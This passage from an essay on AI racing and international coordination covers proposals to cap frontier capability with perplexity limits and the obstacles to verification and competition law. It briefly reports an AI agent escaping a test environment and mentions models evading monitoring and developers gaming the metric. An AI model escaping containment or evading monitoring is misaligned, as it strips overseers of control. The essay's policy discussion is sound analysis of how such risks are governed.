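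Much therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds. It probably adds some, because every additional capable model can escape, be stolen or help an attacker. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a country cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed.

### Signs of possible coordination

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not commit the government to anything, but it makes it harder to believe that Chinese leaders are indifferent to the danger.

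American developers were moving in a similar direction. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment. The company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is why it wants rules for everyone. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

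A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. A lower score means better prediction, so a limit would forbid training a model below a certain score. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, accepting that they would help competitors.

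Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's figures in return. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, offered to collaborate but identified three weaknesses. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details:

- The measure misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same score for predicting text, but 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable, with 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
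- Developers could make the score worse without making the model weaker.
- Developers might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions.

Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of the second problem. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it treats any text with a Z as impossible. They want technical auditors to look for subtler tricks and a third party to settle disputes. They also warn of overhang, meaning progress that developers discover but are not allowed to use. Someone could steal it, or a company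 that broke the agreement could use it to advance very quickly. They still think an imperfect limit would be better than none.

In the race model, publishing capability figures can make things worse, because companies take more risks when they know they are close together. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Pachocki and Kaplan are betting that the gain in trust from publishing outweighs the added risk, which is reasonable only if the figures lead to an actual limit.

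Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported. American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, but publicly supporting the same policy does not by itself prove an agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. A limit set by law would largely avoid the problem, because each company would be obeying the government rather than agreeing with its rivals.

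Social media companies found it easier to cooperate. From 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shared digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos so that each could find copies on its own service. Sharing them did not require any company to sell a weaker product than its competitors.

### What an international agreement would have to solve

Countries could regulate social media separately because each got most of the benefit of its own rules. Australia did not need China's consent to set an age limit, and a platform cannot escape European law by moving its servers while it still serves Europeans. AI developers, however, can train models elsewhere. In an article summarised in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), the journalist Casey Newton points out that they can move data centres to other states, other countries "or even into space". A country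 that restrains its own developers also remains exposed to a pathogen designed with a foreign model.

An agreement would need only a few countries at first, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. But those countries would have to check on each other, and counting chips would not be enough because it does not show what the chips are being used to train. The auditors Larsen and colleagues describe would read the training code and data, which neither government would readily show to the other. Checks would also have to be quick. METR estimates that the length of tasks AI models can complete has recently doubled every 4.3 months. At that rate, a country that cheated for six months could have models that complete tasks about 2.6 times as long.

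Military models would be especially difficult to cover in an agreement between China and the United States. Each government would want to exempt its own, but a military model can escape or fall into the wrong hands like any other. No court or regulator could fine either country as the European Commission fined X, so the two would have to agree on penalties they could impose on each other, such as cutting off chips or lifting the limits on their own models. China could also reject a limit that froze an American lead, as the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

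A duty to warn other countries when a model escapes would be easier to negotiate, because it would not require any country to give up a lead. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention creating a similar duty for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl.
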